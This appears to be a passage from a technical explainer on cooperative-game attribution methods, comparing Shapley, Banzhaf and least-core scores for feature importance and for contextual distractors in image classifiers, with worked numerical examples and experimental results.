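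The Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values do satisfy counterfactuality in games where adding a feature always raises the worth, but many models don't meet this condition. Naudot and colleagues suggest using leave-one-out for decisions about individual features, and the Shapley or Banzhaf value for a broader picture across subsets.

### Changing the game or changing the rule

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* uses both rules to score how much each feature protects a classification from changing. The game it applies them to does not describe the prediction gap. The method first finds every minimal set of features whose values, when changed, can change the class while all other features stay fixed.

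In the paper's example, a classifier has three features, and no change to a single feature alters the class of the explained input. Changing features 1 and 2 together can alter it in one way, features 1 and 3 in four ways, and features 2 and 3 in two ways. These three pairs are the minimal sets. Holding feature 1 fixed rules out the first five of these seven alterations. The worth of a subset is the number of alterations it rules out divided by the number of minimal sets, so feature 1 alone is worth 5/3 and all three features together are worth 7/3.

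The Shapley scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 7/3, but this total describes alterations, not a prediction. The Banzhaf scores are the same here because each minimal set contains only two features. With larger sets the two can differ, and the Banzhaf scores then satisfy only γ-efficiency, which allows a different total.

Both versions give a nonzero score to exactly those features that belong to at least one minimal set. SHAP does not guarantee this, and it can give a feature in a minimal set a score of 0. Naudot and colleagues note that critics first blamed the Shapley value for this problem, but later work traced it to the game.

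The paper's experiments allow a rough comparison between changing the rule and changing the game. They compare rankings using a similarity score that gives most weight to the top features and reaches 0.97 when the top five are identical. The two versions had an average similarity of at least 0.95 on nine of ten datasets, and 0.83 on the tenth. The average similarity between the Shapley version and absolute SHAP scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. These results fit Il Idrissi and colleagues' view that the game matters more than the rule, although small minimal sets may explain some of the agreement between the two versions.

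The new game's scores can be slow to compute. For boosted trees on a dataset of vehicles, they took 493 seconds per input on average, compared with 0.001 seconds for SHAP.

### When the total limits a misleading score

In the least core, efficiency does more than fix the total. Nagarajan and colleagues use the least core to explain images with *contextual distractors*, which are regions that lower the explained class's score when added to the rest of the image but may raise it when little else is visible.

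Suppose an image has two genuine patches, worth 5 each and 10 together. A distractor adds 2 on its own, adds 1 when one patch is present, and subtracts 1 when both are. The full image is therefore worth 9. The distractor's Shapley score is (2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

The least core makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. The genuine patches are worth 10 and the distractor alone is worth 2, but the scores must sum to 9, so the shortfalls of these two groups sum to 3. The larger shortfall is smallest when both are 1.5, which gives the patches 8.5 between them and the distractor 0.5. Without efficiency, we could give the patches their full 10 and the distractor any score we liked.

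A distractor's least-core score is at most the effect of adding it to the otherwise complete image plus the largest shortfall. In this example, that limit is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. A semivalue can exceed the limit because it also averages over smaller contexts. Nagarajan and colleagues show that if a distractor's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible, moving a semivalue's weight towards larger contexts lowers the distractor's score. Leave-one-out, which puts all the weight on the largest context, would give it −1.

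In an experiment with red markers, the marker raised the "cat" score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. In most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

They also examined natural photographs, including one of a stove with a fire and one of a flagpole with a US flag. The table's third column shows how the class score changes when the region is added to a subset that already contains strong evidence for the class.

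| Photograph | Distractor | Change in class score | Shapley | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | fire | −1.19 | 3.60 | 0.85 |
| Flagpole | US flag | −2.82 | 3.76 | 1.77 |

Both rules are efficient, so efficiency does not explain the difference between their scores. The least-core scores are much lower, but they are still positive for regions that reduce the class score in these contexts. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the fire would get the wrong sign from either rule. Neither score is necessarily wrong, because the fire does support "stove" when less of the image is visible.

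Nagarajan and colleagues selected 354 distractors for one network and 108 for another, keeping only regions that usually helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about how common such regions are.

The exact least core also needs a constraint for every subset, which is impractical for images. In the marker experiment, the researchers divided each picture into 64 patches and used 6,400 random subsets, most of which contained about half the patches. The limit on the marker's score comes from the subset of all patches outside the marker, which random sampling would almost never include. The lower least-core scores must therefore have come from other constraints. In a related 2026 paper, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan found that sampling subsets can make harmful features harder to identify, even when it still works well for useful ones.
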